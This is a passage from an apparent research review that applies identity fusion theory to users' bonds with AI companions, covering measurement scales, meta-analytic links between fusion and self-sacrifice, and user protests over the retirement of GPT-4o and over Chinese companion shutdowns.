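| Picture chosen | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average of the four items on union and emotional bond | 6.0 | 6.0 |
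| "I am strong because of…" | 6 | 2 |
| "I make … strong" | 5 | 1 |
| Average of all six items | 5.8 | 4.5 |

Ruth feels she and Otto are one and that each has made the other more capable. Karim feels Juno has taken over. He checks every opinion with it before he speaks, and he thinks he has become weaker and that Juno would be the same without him. Both would count as fused in a study that used only the circles. Fusion theory would predict that Ruth will stand up for Otto, but it gives much less reason to expect this of Karim, although losing Juno might distress him more.

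The full average separates them, but not very well. Karim's 4.5 is above the midpoint of the scale, and a mildly fond user who answered three items with 4 and three with 5 would get the same score. Averaging works when the two parts of fusion, oneness and reciprocal strength, rise and fall together. Until researchers know whether this happens with AI companions, they should report the two separately. They would also need to write more strength items, because a score based on only two would be unreliable.

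### What researchers have used with AI instead

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Users chose one of seven IOS pictures based on how they felt about their companion at that moment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used the same kind of item in experiments with an AI assistant and also had participants place the assistant on a line from tool to friend. The IOS pictures look like the fusion item, but they measure closeness and none shows total inclusion, so nobody who took the IOS could count as fused under the original scoring rule.

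*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* reports that active users felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. The comparison with a friend makes this result easier to interpret than a closeness score for the chatbot alone. But people can feel very close to someone and still see that person as entirely separate from themselves.

Other studies measure how much a person uses a chatbot. The Chatbot Intensity Scale in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) combines the number of chatbots someone talks to, the time they spend each day, how emotionally connected they feel, and how far chatting is part of their routine. Someone who spends hours with a dozen characters could score high without feeling united with any of them. The study also measured self-disclosure, with statements such as finding it easier to share personal information with a character. Self-disclosure may plausibly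 lead someone to feel understood, but it isn't a measure of union.

*Beyond Overlap*, by He, Lee and Yao, provides the broadest comparison of scales and introduced the Inclusion of AI in Self scale (IAIS). They adapted the IAIS from a scale about people's relationship with nature. Respondents answer four questions by choosing pictures of circles that represent themselves and AI. The pictures vary in how much the circles overlap, how far apart they are, how central AI is to the self, and how large AI's circle is.

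The researchers gave the scale to 195 Chinese university students, 513 Chinese employees, and a mixed sample of 240 students and employees. In the first two samples, a single factor explained about 65% of the variation in answers. The third sample also supported a single factor, though less clearly.

He and colleagues compared the IAIS with several existing scales. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) measures attachment with seven items, one of which is "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection." The AI identity scale has nine items about how much people feel energised by AI, related to it and dependent on it when they think about themselves. A chatbot dependence scale covers problems such as difficulty controlling time spent on chatbots. Two others measure AI literacy and AI self-efficacy, which is confidence in achieving things with AI's help. The table gives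 each scale's correlation with the IAIS.

| Scale | Students (195) | Employees (513) | Mixed sample (240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI identity | .60 | .68 | .58 |
| AI self-efficacy | .50 | .47 | – |
| Chatbot dependence | .45 | – | – |
| Attachment to AI (EHARS) | .39 | – | – |
| AI literacy | .20 | .43 | – |
| Feeling threatened by AI, 15 days later | – | – | −.36 |

The moderate correlation with attachment is good evidence that including AI in the self differs from being attached to it. The evidence that it also differs from AI identity is weaker. Among employees, the correlation between those two scales was .81 after correction for measurement error. The IAIS failed one standard test, which requires a scale to be more closely related to its own items than to any other scale (.74 against .81). It passed two other tests, so the scales are not interchangeable, but they overlap heavily. Anyone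 who adds a fusion scale would have to show that it measures something different from both.

The four pictures in the IAIS together correlated more strongly with attachment (.39) and dependence (.45) than the overlap picture did alone (.30 and .36). This suggests that studies that use only one picture do not capture part of how people relate to AI. The IAIS and the overlap picture correlated at .82 among students, partly because the overlap picture is one of the four.

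### Why inclusion in the self is not yet fusion

None of the four IAIS pictures shows what the person does for the AI. He et al. mention a theory in which people and AI develop together, but their items cover only AI's place in the self. This fits the scale's origin in self-expansion theory, which is about what people take into the self rather than what they give back.

One of the pictures may measure the loss of an active self. He et al. interpret a larger AI circle as a sign that someone hands over more of their thinking and emotional life to AI and finds it harder to function without it. On this interpretation, Karim would score high, although fusion theory would not count him as fused.

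The target also differs, because IAIS respondents describe their relationship with "AI", which might mean a search tool at work, a writing assistant, or all such systems together. Students averaged 4.80 on the seven-step overlap item and employees 4.88, both above the midpoint. People who use AI every day for their work probably accept readily that it has become part of how they do things, but the average office worker in the sample is very unlikely to make a sacrifice for it.

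The link between IAIS scores and feeling threatened supports this interpretation. In the mixed sample, people with higher scores were less worried 15 days later that AI would replace them at work. He and colleagues suggest that these people see AI's abilities as an extension of their own. Self-expansion would predict this, but the result doesn't show whether they would defend AI against anyone. The study didn't measure their worry at the start, so it can't show that including AI in the self reduced it.

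The IAIS could still be useful in research on companions. If its items named the companion, such as "Otto", instead of "AI", it would measure oneness in more detail than the single fusion picture does. A few added items could cover reciprocal strength, which it doesn't measure. He and colleagues propose studying users of Replika and Character.AI next, because they suspect that including a companion in the self has different effects from including a human partner.

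### Estimating fusion from what people write

Researchers might be able to measure fusion from the thousands of messages that companion users write, instead of using a questionnaire. The Cognitive Linguistic Identity Fusion Score (CLIFS), which Wright and colleagues developed, estimates a person's score on the verbal scale from a piece of writing. It is based on the idea that a strongly fused person uses words for the self and words for the target almost interchangeably.

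The program tests this by hiding words. It first hides every mention of the target, and a language model estimates how likely "I", "me" or "my" would be in each gap. Then it hides the words for the self and estimates how likely words for the target would be there. Wright and colleagues combine the two results, *a* and *b*, with a harmonic mean:

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

This combined score is low whenever either result is low. If *a* were 0.8 and *b* were 0.2, for example, it would be 0.32, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The program also estimates how easily family words such as "brother" could replace the target. A statistical model that Wright and colleagues trained on essays with known fusion scores then makes the final estimate from these figures, word counts and more general features of the text.

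The essays came from 871 Americans, who each wrote for six to eight minutes about their country, religion or university and also took the verbal scale. On essays the program had not seen, its estimates correlated .63 with the writers' scores and were off by about one point on average. In a separate test on 97 essays about universities, its estimates correlated .69 with the writers' scores, compared with .63 for a research assistant who rated the same essays. There was only one human rater, but the result is good for such short texts. An older text index, which has a component named after fusion, had a correlation of about zero with the verbal scale in Wright and colleagues' tests.

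Wright and colleagues warn that CLIFS may not work for targets outside the three it was trained on. To widen the range, they added 346 essays that GPT-4o wrote in the voice of people with low, medium or high fusion with targets such as a sibling, a romantic partner or a favorite brand. This improved results on the real essays, but CLIFS learned about bonds with a single partner only from a chatbot's imitation of fused people.

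Chat logs would cause more basic problems. Ruth would refer to Otto by name in an essay, but in a chat she calls it "you", which is not on the program's list of target words. The program also detects names of organisations, places, and national, religious or political groups, but not names of individuals, so it would miss "Otto" unless someone added the name. It does count "we" and "us" as mentions of the target. It would therefore count "Can we shorten the second paragraph?" as a reference to a group that includes Ruth, but find no target in "I need you".

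Role-play makes this worse. When a user writes "I swear to you, brother, that we will die together", the "I" may be a medieval knight. CLIFS treats the sentence's plural pronouns and family language as signs of fusion, but they reveal little about the user. Most of the Character.AI sessions that Zhang and colleagues collected included role-play, so removing a few strange conversations would not solve the problem. The chatbot's replies could also cause errors if they stayed in the text, because a companion that often wrote "we are one" could raise the score of a user who never agreed.

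Researchers could remove the chatbot's messages, add "you" and the companion's name to the word list, and exclude role-play. Even then they would need new training data, because people reveal different things when they describe a relationship than when they are interacting within it. The same caution applies to classifying real chats for signs that a user's identity is enmeshed with the AI's. A simpler option is to copy the original method by having users write about their companion for a few minutes, outside the app, before they take the verbal scale.

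### What a validation study would need

The first step is to find out how users understand the reworded items. For the IAIS, He and colleagues had seven experts rate the pictures and interviewed ten people about what the pictures meant. Researchers could similarly interview companion users to learn what they think of when they read "I make Otto strong", and whether people who role-play answer as themselves or as their characters.

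Several hundred companion users would then need to answer the fusion items together with EHARS, the IOS or IAIS, and a scale of dependence. The sample should include people with weak bonds. *Digital Companionship* surveyed only people who had used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week for at least a month. That suited its purpose, but a validation study that recruited this way would miss many of the low scores. If the fusion items clustered separately from the other scales' items, as they did from identification items in 2011, that would be good evidence of discriminant validity. If they correlated with attachment as strongly as the IAIS did with AI identity among employees, a separate fusion scale would add little.

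The same people should also rate a sibling or close friend. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a 5 for Otto means the same as a 5 for a sister. Ratings of the company and of other users would show whether people distinguish among these targets. Some correlation would be reasonable, because fusion with one target can strengthen fusion with a related one, but nearly identical scores would suggest that the items measure general enthusiasm for AI. Samples from more than one country would also help, since He and colleagues tested the IAIS only in China and warn that people elsewhere may understand the pictures differently.

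The stability of IAIS scores needs a longer test. He and colleagues retested only 30 students and 30 employees, after two weeks. In research on groups, strongly fused people's scores correlated between .54 and .62 over several months. If users' scores for a companion changed widely from week to week, they would seem to reflect mood more than fusion.

The most important test is whether the scale predicts behavior that attachment, closeness and hours of use do not. The usual outcome questions, about fighting and dying for a group, would need rewording because nobody can physically attack an AI companion. Researchers could instead offer users a real choice, such as giving up part of their survey payment to keep their companion unchanged. They could also repeat the 2009 unwanted-praise experiment with companion users. If the praise made only high scorers more willing to defend their companion,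 the scale would be measuring something that existing studies of AI companions have missed.

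## What does fusion predict when the target is a group, a leader or a cause?

People who are strongly fused with a country, a leader or a cause are more willing than others to say they would fight and die for it. There are no studies of fusion with AI companions, so any prediction about Ruth and Otto has to start from this finding, which is the best documented one about fusion. But the strength of the link varies considerably between studies and seems to depend on whether people feel threatened. Most of the evidence also concerns what people say they would do rather than what they have done.

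### How researchers ask about dying for a group

The usual measure is the fight-and-die scale, seven statements that respondents agree or disagree with. One is "Hurting other people is acceptable if it means protecting my group." Others are about whether respondents would fight someone who physically threatened another group member, or give up their life to save a member.

Another test adapts the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one person to save them. In the fusion version, the person sacrificed is the respondent. Mason, Winter and colleagues (2022), in *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists*, put two such dilemmas to people demonstrating outside the British Parliament for or against leaving the European Union. In one, the activists could let the trolley kill five people from their own side or jump onto the track and die in their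 place. In the other, they could stand by, die to save five opponents while one ally was killed, or die to save one ally while five opponents were killed.

The study had only 65 participants. Most counted as fused with their side on the verbal fusion scale, and those who did were more willing to take extreme action in the hypothetical scenarios. Participants answered during the demonstration, which may have made heroic answers easier to give.

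In an experiment that Swann and colleagues describe, asking for an immediate gut reaction to a trolley dilemma made strongly fused Spaniards more willing to die for other Spaniards, but not for northern Europeans. Their willingness therefore seems to come more from a quick emotional response than from weighing up lives. Respondents risked nothing by answering, so their answers may not predict what they would do in a real emergency.

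### The average correlation and its spread

Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*, combined 90 studies with 36,880 participants. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for the target was .50, or .46 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than weak ones. The team included Gómez and others who had helped develop the theory, but they also collected unpublished studies, whose average correlation was about the same.

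A correlation of .50 means that differences in fusion account for 25% (.50 squared) of the variation in people's answers. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about two in three people with above-average fusion would also be above average in willingness to make sacrifices, compared with one in two if the scores were unrelated. People who are above average may still be unwilling, as the fused students in the first 2009 experiment still leaned towards no.

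Swann and colleagues report that the correlation between fusion with one's country and willingness to defend it violently ranged from .61 in Poland to .32 in China. Fusion would account for about 37% of the variation in willingness in Poland and 10% in China. By the same calculation as before, about 71 of every 100 Poles with above-average fusion would be above average in willingness, compared with 60 of every 100 Chinese people. If the correlation for AI companions were close to China's, a fusion score would be a weak predictor of what an individual user would do.

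Varmann and colleagues found a rather different pattern across countries, with no significant difference between China and Spain. Their highest figure was for Italy (.74) and their lowest for the United Kingdom (.17), but Italy's came from three results and the United Kingdom's from one. Spain and the United States supplied 85 of the 106 results in the analysis.

Chance explained less than 10% of the variation between results. Based on the spread that Varmann and colleagues report, the true correlation in a new study would probably fall very roughly between .2 and .7. They tested whether age, country, kind of target or choice of questionnaire explained the differences. Several of these mattered, but together they left most of the spread unexplained. The table gives some of the averages.

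| Studies grouped by | Average correlation | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| **Fusion measure** | | |
| Verbal fusion scale | .52 | 85 |
| Five pictures of circles | .41 | 14 |
| DIFI | .33 | 6 |
| **Outcome** | | |
| Fighting, dying or other sacrifice | .49 | 87 |
| Extreme collective action, such as violent protest | .61 | 7 |
| Hostility to another group | .43 | 7 |
| **Target** | | |
| One's own nation | .48 | 75 |
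| A group one doesn't belong to | .62 | 10 |

The high figure for groups that people don't belong to comes from research on outsiders who take up another group's struggle. Varmann and colleagues suggest that fusing with such a group may take more emotional involvement than fusing with one's country of birth. People aren't born into a bond with a chatbot either, so users who fuse with one might be unusually committed. But these outsiders had joined a political conflict, which is itself a reason for extreme action. The analysis also left out brands, values and animals, so its average covers only fusion with people.

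### Is fusion a better predictor than identification?

Group identification also predicts extreme answers, with an average correlation of .37 in the same analysis. Fusion had a clear advantage in published studies and none in unpublished ones, which could mean that journals favored studies in which fusion was the stronger predictor. But in the 30 studies that measured both, Varmann and colleagues found a correlation of .48 for fusion and .37 for identification, and this difference didn't vary significantly between published and unpublished work.

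The result also depends on how researchers measure identification. Mael and Ashforth's widely used identification scale, which includes statements such as "When someone criticises [group], it feels like a personal insult", predicted extreme answers about as well as the verbal fusion scale did. Varmann and colleagues offer two explanations. The identification scale may come close to measuring fusion. Or identification may predict extreme answers as well as fusion does when its items are worded as strongly, in which case the two scales might be measuring the same thing.

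Overlap between the questions may also inflate the correlation for fusion. One of the seven fusion items says that the respondent would do more for the group than other members would. Anyone who agrees with that has already made a claim about sacrifice, and will probably agree with a statement about fighting for the group too. Since this item doesn't work for a private companion, a study of Ruth and Otto would avoid the problem, but it might also find a weaker link.

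### Fusion with Donald Trump

A politician is a closer parallel to Otto than a country is, because a politician is a single individual with a name and a recognizable way of talking. In the best-known research on such a target, Kunst, Dovidio and Thomsen (2019) studied Republicans' fusion with Donald Trump. According to Swann and colleagues, fusion with Trump predicted willingness to violently persecute Muslims, immigrants, Iranians and political opponents. The link was especially strong among people whom the researchers had led to feel that the United States was under threat, for example from job losses or a drug epidemic.

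Varmann and colleagues, including Kunst, add that fused Republicans were the most willing to persecute minorities and opponents if Trump advocated it. The research therefore asked people whether they would harm others at a leader's request, as well as whether they would defend him against attacks. A fusion scale doesn't measure willingness to follow instructions, and a supporter might agree to follow them because they trust Trump's judgment or already dislike the people he names.

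Loyalty to a leader can outweigh loyalty to the leader's organization. Swann and colleagues report that most of Trump's supporters were more loyal to him than to the Republican Party. In another study, however, Hillary Clinton's supporters were more fused with the Democratic Party than with her.

In *Identity fusion and support for political authoritarianism*, Martel, Moniz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,498 supporters of Trump or Joe Biden a week before the 2020 election. They surveyed some of them again a week after it, and 598 a third time a week after January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters tried to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. Respondents answered three of the seven verbal fusion items about their candidate, their party and the United States. They also said whether the opposing party endangered the American way of life, and whether they would support measures against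 it such as disbanding Congress or locking up important people in the media.

Trump supporters who were more fused with him saw Democrats as a greater threat, and those who saw a greater threat supported the authoritarian measures more. Biden's supporters did not show the same pattern. Fusion with the United States was instead associated with seeing the other party as less threatening and with less support for the measures, mainly among Trump's supporters.

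Martel and colleagues had predicted the difference between the two candidates because Biden had no history of endorsing authoritarian action. If they are right, what fused followers support depends partly on what the leader stands for. But Biden had also won the election, so his supporters had less reason to feel threatened, and a comparison of two politicians can't separate these explanations.

Fusion with Trump declined after his defeat. The decline may have been larger than the survey shows, because his less fused supporters were more likely to drop out of the study. Even so, fusion before the insurrection predicted how people's views changed afterwards.

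A bond with Trump differs from a bond with a companion in several ways that probably affect behavior. Most of Trump's followers have never met him, whereas Otto talks to Ruth every evening and remembers what she says. But Trump's followers have a party, millions of allies and clear opponents, and Ruth has none of these. Trump could also tell his followers that his enemies were theirs, as he did in a warning after his indictments that Swann and colleagues quote: "they're not coming after me. They're coming after you". To followers who already felt one with him, this presented his legal trouble as an attack on them personally.

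### Guns, abortion and rival explanations

People who would die for a cause might just believe in it strongly, without feeling that it is part of who they are. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) tested this in the six studies of guns and abortion described earlier, which compared fusion with sacred values. They also measured moral conviction, the feeling that a position follows from one's basic sense of right and wrong.

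Five of the studies took place in the United States and one in Spain. Participants completed all three measures and a fight-and-die scale reworded for the cause, with items such as "I would fight someone threatening my position on gun control". The table shows how many points willingness to fight and die rose on a seven-point scale for each extra point of fusion, with the two rival measures held constant.

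| Study | Cause | Participants | Effect of fusion | Other significant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guns | 291 | 0.18 | Sacred values (0.08) |
| 2 | Guns | 108 | 0.37 | None |
| 3 | Guns | 113 | 0.14 (p = .054) | None |
| 4 | Abortion | 275 | 0.29 | None |
| 5 | Abortion | 288 | 0.35 | Moral convictions (0.24) |
| 6 | Abortion (Spain) | 197 | 0.24 | None |

Fusion was the strongest predictor every time, although it narrowly missed statistical significance in the third study and its lead over sacred values was only marginal in the first. In the sixth study, some participants received feedback, supposedly from psychologists, that contradicted most of their views of themselves. Each additional point of fusion was associated with 0.43 points more willingness among these participants, compared with 0.14 among those who received no feedback. This resembles the result of the unwanted-praise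 experiments. But the feedback also strengthened the effect of moral convictions, so it doesn't clearly distinguish fusion from the other predictors. In three other studies, writing exercises that reminded people of who they were made no difference.

Martel and colleagues acknowledge that fusion may have been a better predictor than sacred values because its questionnaire was better. The fusion items express positive feelings about the cause, while the sacred values items express refusal to give something up. They also note that people are bad at predicting whether they could resist pressure, which would make answers to the sacred values items unreliable. The same objection applies to their own outcome measure, since people are presumably no better at predicting whether they would die for a position on gun control.

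It's also unclear what respondents mean when they agree that they would fight someone who threatens an opinion. They may be thinking of an argument, a political campaign or a punch, or just expressing how strongly they feel. An item about fighting someone who threatens Otto would have the same problem.

The most useful part of this research for studying AI companions is its design. Ruth might defend Otto out of a moral conviction that it is wrong to delete something that may have feelings, and she could hold that conviction without being fused with Otto. To find out whether fusion helps predict her behavior beyond moral conviction, researchers would have to measure both, as Martel and colleagues did with abortion.

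### Fusion plus threat

Swann and colleagues conclude that strong fusion tends to predict support for violence only when the violence would defend the target against an imminent danger. The fight-and-die scale partly builds in this condition, because many of its items describe someone attacking or threatening the group.

Other evidence doesn't depend on the wording of that scale. In one experiment, people who were more fused with their own group felt warmer towards another group, unless the researchers had first presented the other group as a threat. In the Bangsamoro region of the Philippines, which has a history of violent conflict, fused people were more trusting towards outsiders they viewed favourably. In long-term research in Israel, strongly fused Jews' support for hostility against Palestinians depended on Palestinian attacks.

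Whitehouse therefore attributes violence to fusion combined with threat, as do several related theories. On this view, a person can be strongly fused for years without doing anything dramatic, until something appears to endanger the target. The response is also specific to the target. Fusion with Spain predicts willingness to fight for Spain but not for Europe as a whole, and fusion with a football club predicts violence towards rival fans but not towards relatives. If this carries over to AI companions, Ruth's fusion with Otto would give little reason to expect her to defend chatbots in general.

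Kristinsdottir and colleagues add two conditions: that people see the other side as evil or less than human, and that their own group approves of violence. They cite analyses of texts by convicted terrorists and by online groups whose members committed violence. These texts contained more signs of fusion, threat, demonization and approval of violence than the writings of non-violent groups did. The researchers inferred fusion from the language because the writers had not completed a fusion scale. Such studies also begin with people who have already been violent, so they can't be used to estimate how many others have all four characteristics and never hurt anyone.

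Fused people also seem to need a moral justification for fighting. Swann and colleagues report research in which fusion predicted violence only among people convinced it was justified. Kunst, Boos and colleagues (2018), in *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others’ political struggles*, found something similar among foreigners preparing to join a Kurdish militia against the Islamic State. The more fused they were with the Kurds, the more likely they were to join and support the fight, but only insasmuch as they felt their politics morally obliged them to. Their answers were less hypothetical than those of students or online volunteers because they were already preparing to go to war.

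The group's own norms probably also matter, though researchers have studied them less. Swann and colleagues suggest that fusion with Quakers or pacifists should have little to do with violence, and might even make it less likely. They also use norms to explain the gap between Poland and China, since some cultures may be more comfortable than others with openly endorsing state violence.

Ruth has no reason to defend Otto during an ordinary evening together. She might if a company planned to delete the companion, a regulator wanted to ban it, or her sister urged her to give it up. Even then, fusion theory would predict a strong reaction mainly if Ruth saw the act as a real danger to Otto and thought that resisting it was right. Research on users who have lost companions needs to measure how threatened they felt as well as how close they were to the companion.

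### Does fusion cause the willingness?

Most of the 90 studies measured fusion and willingness at the same time, so they can't show whether either causes the other. Something else could cause both. A man who has fought for his country, for instance, might be more fused with it and more willing to fight for it again, even if neither causes the other. Varmann and colleagues think the average correlation of .50 is probably inflated, because correlations tend to shrink when researchers use experiments or follow people over time.

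Swann and colleagues cite an experiment in which increasing people's fusion with their group also increased how willing they said they were to fight and die for it. In other experiments, reported in the 2024 paper *Feeling Understood fosters identity fusion*, making people feel that their group saw them accurately raised their fusion, which in turn predicted this willingness. The paper also considered whether fusion instead makes people feel understood, which then makes them willing to fight, but found no evidence for this.

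These experiments make it more likely that fusion has some causal effect, but they can't completely isolate that effect. People who feel understood by their group may become more fused with it and also, out of gratitude, more willing to defend it. Kunst and colleagues raised left-leaning Americans' fusion with the Kurds by describing the Kurds as living under oppressive occupation instead of as one side in an evenly matched war. That description could also make readers angry, and anger alone might make them want to protest.

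There is also some evidence that fusion with a group and willingness to fight for it can change separately. After a royal corruption scandal and two attempts at regional secession, average fusion with Spain fell, but willingness to fight and die for Spain did not.

### What fused people actually do

Few studies have compared fusion with real behavior, partly because no ethical experiment could ask people to risk their lives. The best-known evidence from a war comes from a study of fighters in Libya's 2011 revolution. Frontline fighters were as fused with their battalion as with their families, while men who provided logistical support were more fused with their families than with their battalion. The study doesn't establish whether strongly fused men volunteered for the front or fighting there fused them with their comrades.

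Some decisions in civilian life also require serious sacrifices. Varmann and colleagues mention research in which people's fusion with another gender group predicted whether they went through with surgery to change their sex. Among students, fusion with their university predicted whether they were still enrolled up to a year later. Staying enrolled is a real decision, though a much smaller commitment than dying for a country, and it is closer to what a companion user might do by keeping up a subscription.

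Donations are another practical measure, as with the students who gave to a needy member of their group and the donors who gave to WildCRU. Swann and colleagues also describe experiments on social exclusion. Fused people who were rejected, either for their personal preferences or for belonging to their group, became more supportive of charitable donations to the group and more determined to stay in it. If companions work the same way, mocking Ruth for talking to Otto could make her more loyal to it.

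Fused people also tend to take the target's failures personally, as fused voters did in the 2008 elections. But fusion can still weaken after a failure, as average fusion with Trump did after his defeat. A study of AI users should measure separately whether they take the AI's failures personally and whether they become less fused with it.

Fusion may also affect what people are willing to believe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion they want to reach. Swann and colleagues cite research in which people more fused with their country or religion were more willing to deny that it had done wrong. In other studies, strongly fused people were willing to tamper with evidence to hide damaging information about their group. People fused with a position on guns or abortion were more willing to censor online comments that opposed it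 than ones that supported it.

Fused people use fewer words that express thinking or doubt in their writing, such as "think" or "unsure". An index that included this measure predicted how long people stayed active in an online political group. But the index estimates fusion from language, and people may also express little doubt because they are well informed or because everyone around them agrees.

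Motivated reasoning takes much less commitment than violence, so researchers may be more likely to find it in companion users. If Otto gave Ruth bad advice about a medicine, she might insist that she had phrased the question badly, or decide not to mention it to a friend who already disapproved of chatbots. But she might do the same without being fused, because she trusted Otto or was embarrassed at having relied on it. For a better test, researchers could show users the same mistake by their own companion and by an unfamiliar chatbot, then see whether the more fused users excused only their own companion.

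## Do users defend an AI system when it is changed or withdrawn?

When companies withdrew AI systems, some users signed petitions, cancelled subscriptions, filed complaints and held a vigil, and a few have kept defending a system for more than a year. Why they do this is less clear, because none of the studies of these protests measured fusion. People who post under a campaign hashtag are also a selected group, probably more upset than most users. But the studies do record protesters' demands and stated reasons, which make some explanations more likely than others.

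### From "give it back" to "don't delete it"

OpenAI launched the language model GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT and replaced it with GPT-5. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Many users pleaded for GPT-4o's return in a Reddit question session with chief executive Sam Altman, and within days paying subscribers could choose it again. This was the only victory of the campaign to save GPT-4o, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

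In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Campaigners demanded that the company stop presenting other models as GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o's supporters replied that ChatGPT had been moving people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o. They posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, and a petition started in April 2025 passed 20,000 signatures.

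OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. Two weeks later, about thirty people gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters with placards, several hundred paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped in their daily lives.

The campaign was still active in October 2026, when the petition had 23,930 signatures, but it was asking for less. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. A separate petition to release the weights for research had only 472 signatures, so many more people had asked for access in ChatGPT than for the model's preservation.

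### What protesters wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, made by 381 accounts on X during the first nine days. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten categories it fitted. About 27% of posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend, and 13% expressed instrumental dependency, or reliance on it as a tool. These figures include the 6.3% that expressed both. More than half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories.

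The 13% figure overstates how many people were defending a work tool. Only 55 posts (3.7%) were about productivity or automating tasks. Another 143 were about feeling valued, confident or understood, which Lai also classes as instrumental. Fusion researchers would probably be more interested in these posts, because feeling understood is close to self-verification. The count of 143 is uncertain, since one researcher found this category in about 10% of posts and the other in about 4%.

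Lai also used word lists to study how people wrote about losing the ability to choose their model. Posts that mentioned this loss were more likely to use the language of rights and consent (27.7%, against 14.9% of other posts). Of the 31 posts with stronger words such as "forced", 51.6% used it. The language of friendship, grief and betrayal was not significantly more common. Lai concludes that the removal of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

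The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A complaint about being forced is close to a complaint about rights, so it isn't surprising that the two appear together. The word lists also missed most of the posts in which human readers saw a loss of choice. Each post captures a single moment, so the study can't show that anyone moved from grief to protest.

Wu's study covers the campaign from August 2025 to March 2026 and includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-4o, sorted the posts by topic, reason and demand. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 10.91% were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions, and only 2.32% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. These percentages don't measure how many users took action. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February.

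About 40% of the classified posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, and some gave two. The table shows how common each reason was. The last two columns, calculated from Wu's percentages, show approximately what share of the posts giving each reason also made a particular demand.

| Reason given | Share of posts with a reason | Also asked for access to GPT-4o | Also demanded that OpenAI explain itself or take responsibility |
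|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% | 34% | 14% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31% | 29% | 11% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | 43% | 72% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | 30% | 31% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% | 25% | 48% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% | 36% | 8% |

The most common reason people gave was their relationship with the model, but those who cited it were not especially likely to ask for the model back. They did so in 34% of posts, compared with 32% of all posts that gave a reason. Explicit demands were more common in posts that argued about rights. Part of this difference comes from the coding rules, which did not count hashtags as demands. If someone wrote only about grief and added "#keep4o", the study recorded no demand, though the person was presumably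 asking for something.

The classification is also provisional. So far Wu has compared the reasons that five language models and one person assigned to 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement on the main categories. Wu has not checked the topics or demands in the same way.

### Which of these motives would fusion predict?

Fusion would most directly predict protest by people who felt a bond with the model and saw its removal as a threat. But Wu's relationship category includes trust, comfort and a sense of safety, which fit attachment just as well. Lai's relational categories also cover companionship, relief from loneliness and one-sided bonds. Neither set of categories records whether users felt one with the model or felt that they made it strong.

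A few individual posts come closer. One user ended a farewell with "Rest in latent space, my love. My home. My soul." That could express union, but people also say such things at funerals for partners they saw as separate from themselves. Another wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", about a companion with that name. This shows that a user can see the persona and the model as inseparable. It indicates what the user was attached to, but not whether the user was fused with it.

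Reciprocal strength might be easiest to find among people who had shaped the model's behavior towards them over months. The closest category in Wu's data is personalised help and shared working history, and 63% of the posts in it also mentioned the relationship. But the category includes help the user received as well as anything the user and the model built together.

People can be angry about losing a useful tool without being fused with it. A designer whose software disappears can be furious because a client is waiting. But it isn't always clear whether the anger comes from practical loss or from fusion. One of the people Lai quotes called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and complained about both the lack of notice and the damage to the business.

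Anger at having no choice doesn't require a bond either. According to reactance theory, which Lai draws on, people try to regain a freedom they feel someone has taken from them. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and someone who had never used the withdrawn model could want the same. Fusion might still intensify this anger, because a fused user would see the company as making decisions about part of who they are. Researchers could test this by checking whether users with higher fusion scores react more strongly to the same restriction.

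### China, summer 2026

The Chinese protests are closer to Ruth's case because people were losing characters they had designed or chosen, rather than one version of a general assistant. On July 3, 2026, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would shut down their customisable agents by July 15, when national rules on human-like AI services took effect. *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！南都曾揭露虚拟伴侣乱象* (付 and 冯, 2026) reported that Tencent had already closed its agents on June 30 and that a companion app from NetEase Cloud Music was to stop on July 14.

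Doubao had 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, according to 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), though the number with companions is unknown. Doubao let people save their chats by hand and recreate their characters in another ByteDance app, but they could not transfer the characters' memories of past conversations.

Many users objected within days. They left bad reviews in app stores and phoned the companies to complain. Some deleted the apps in protest, and others urged people on social media to call the authorities, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026).

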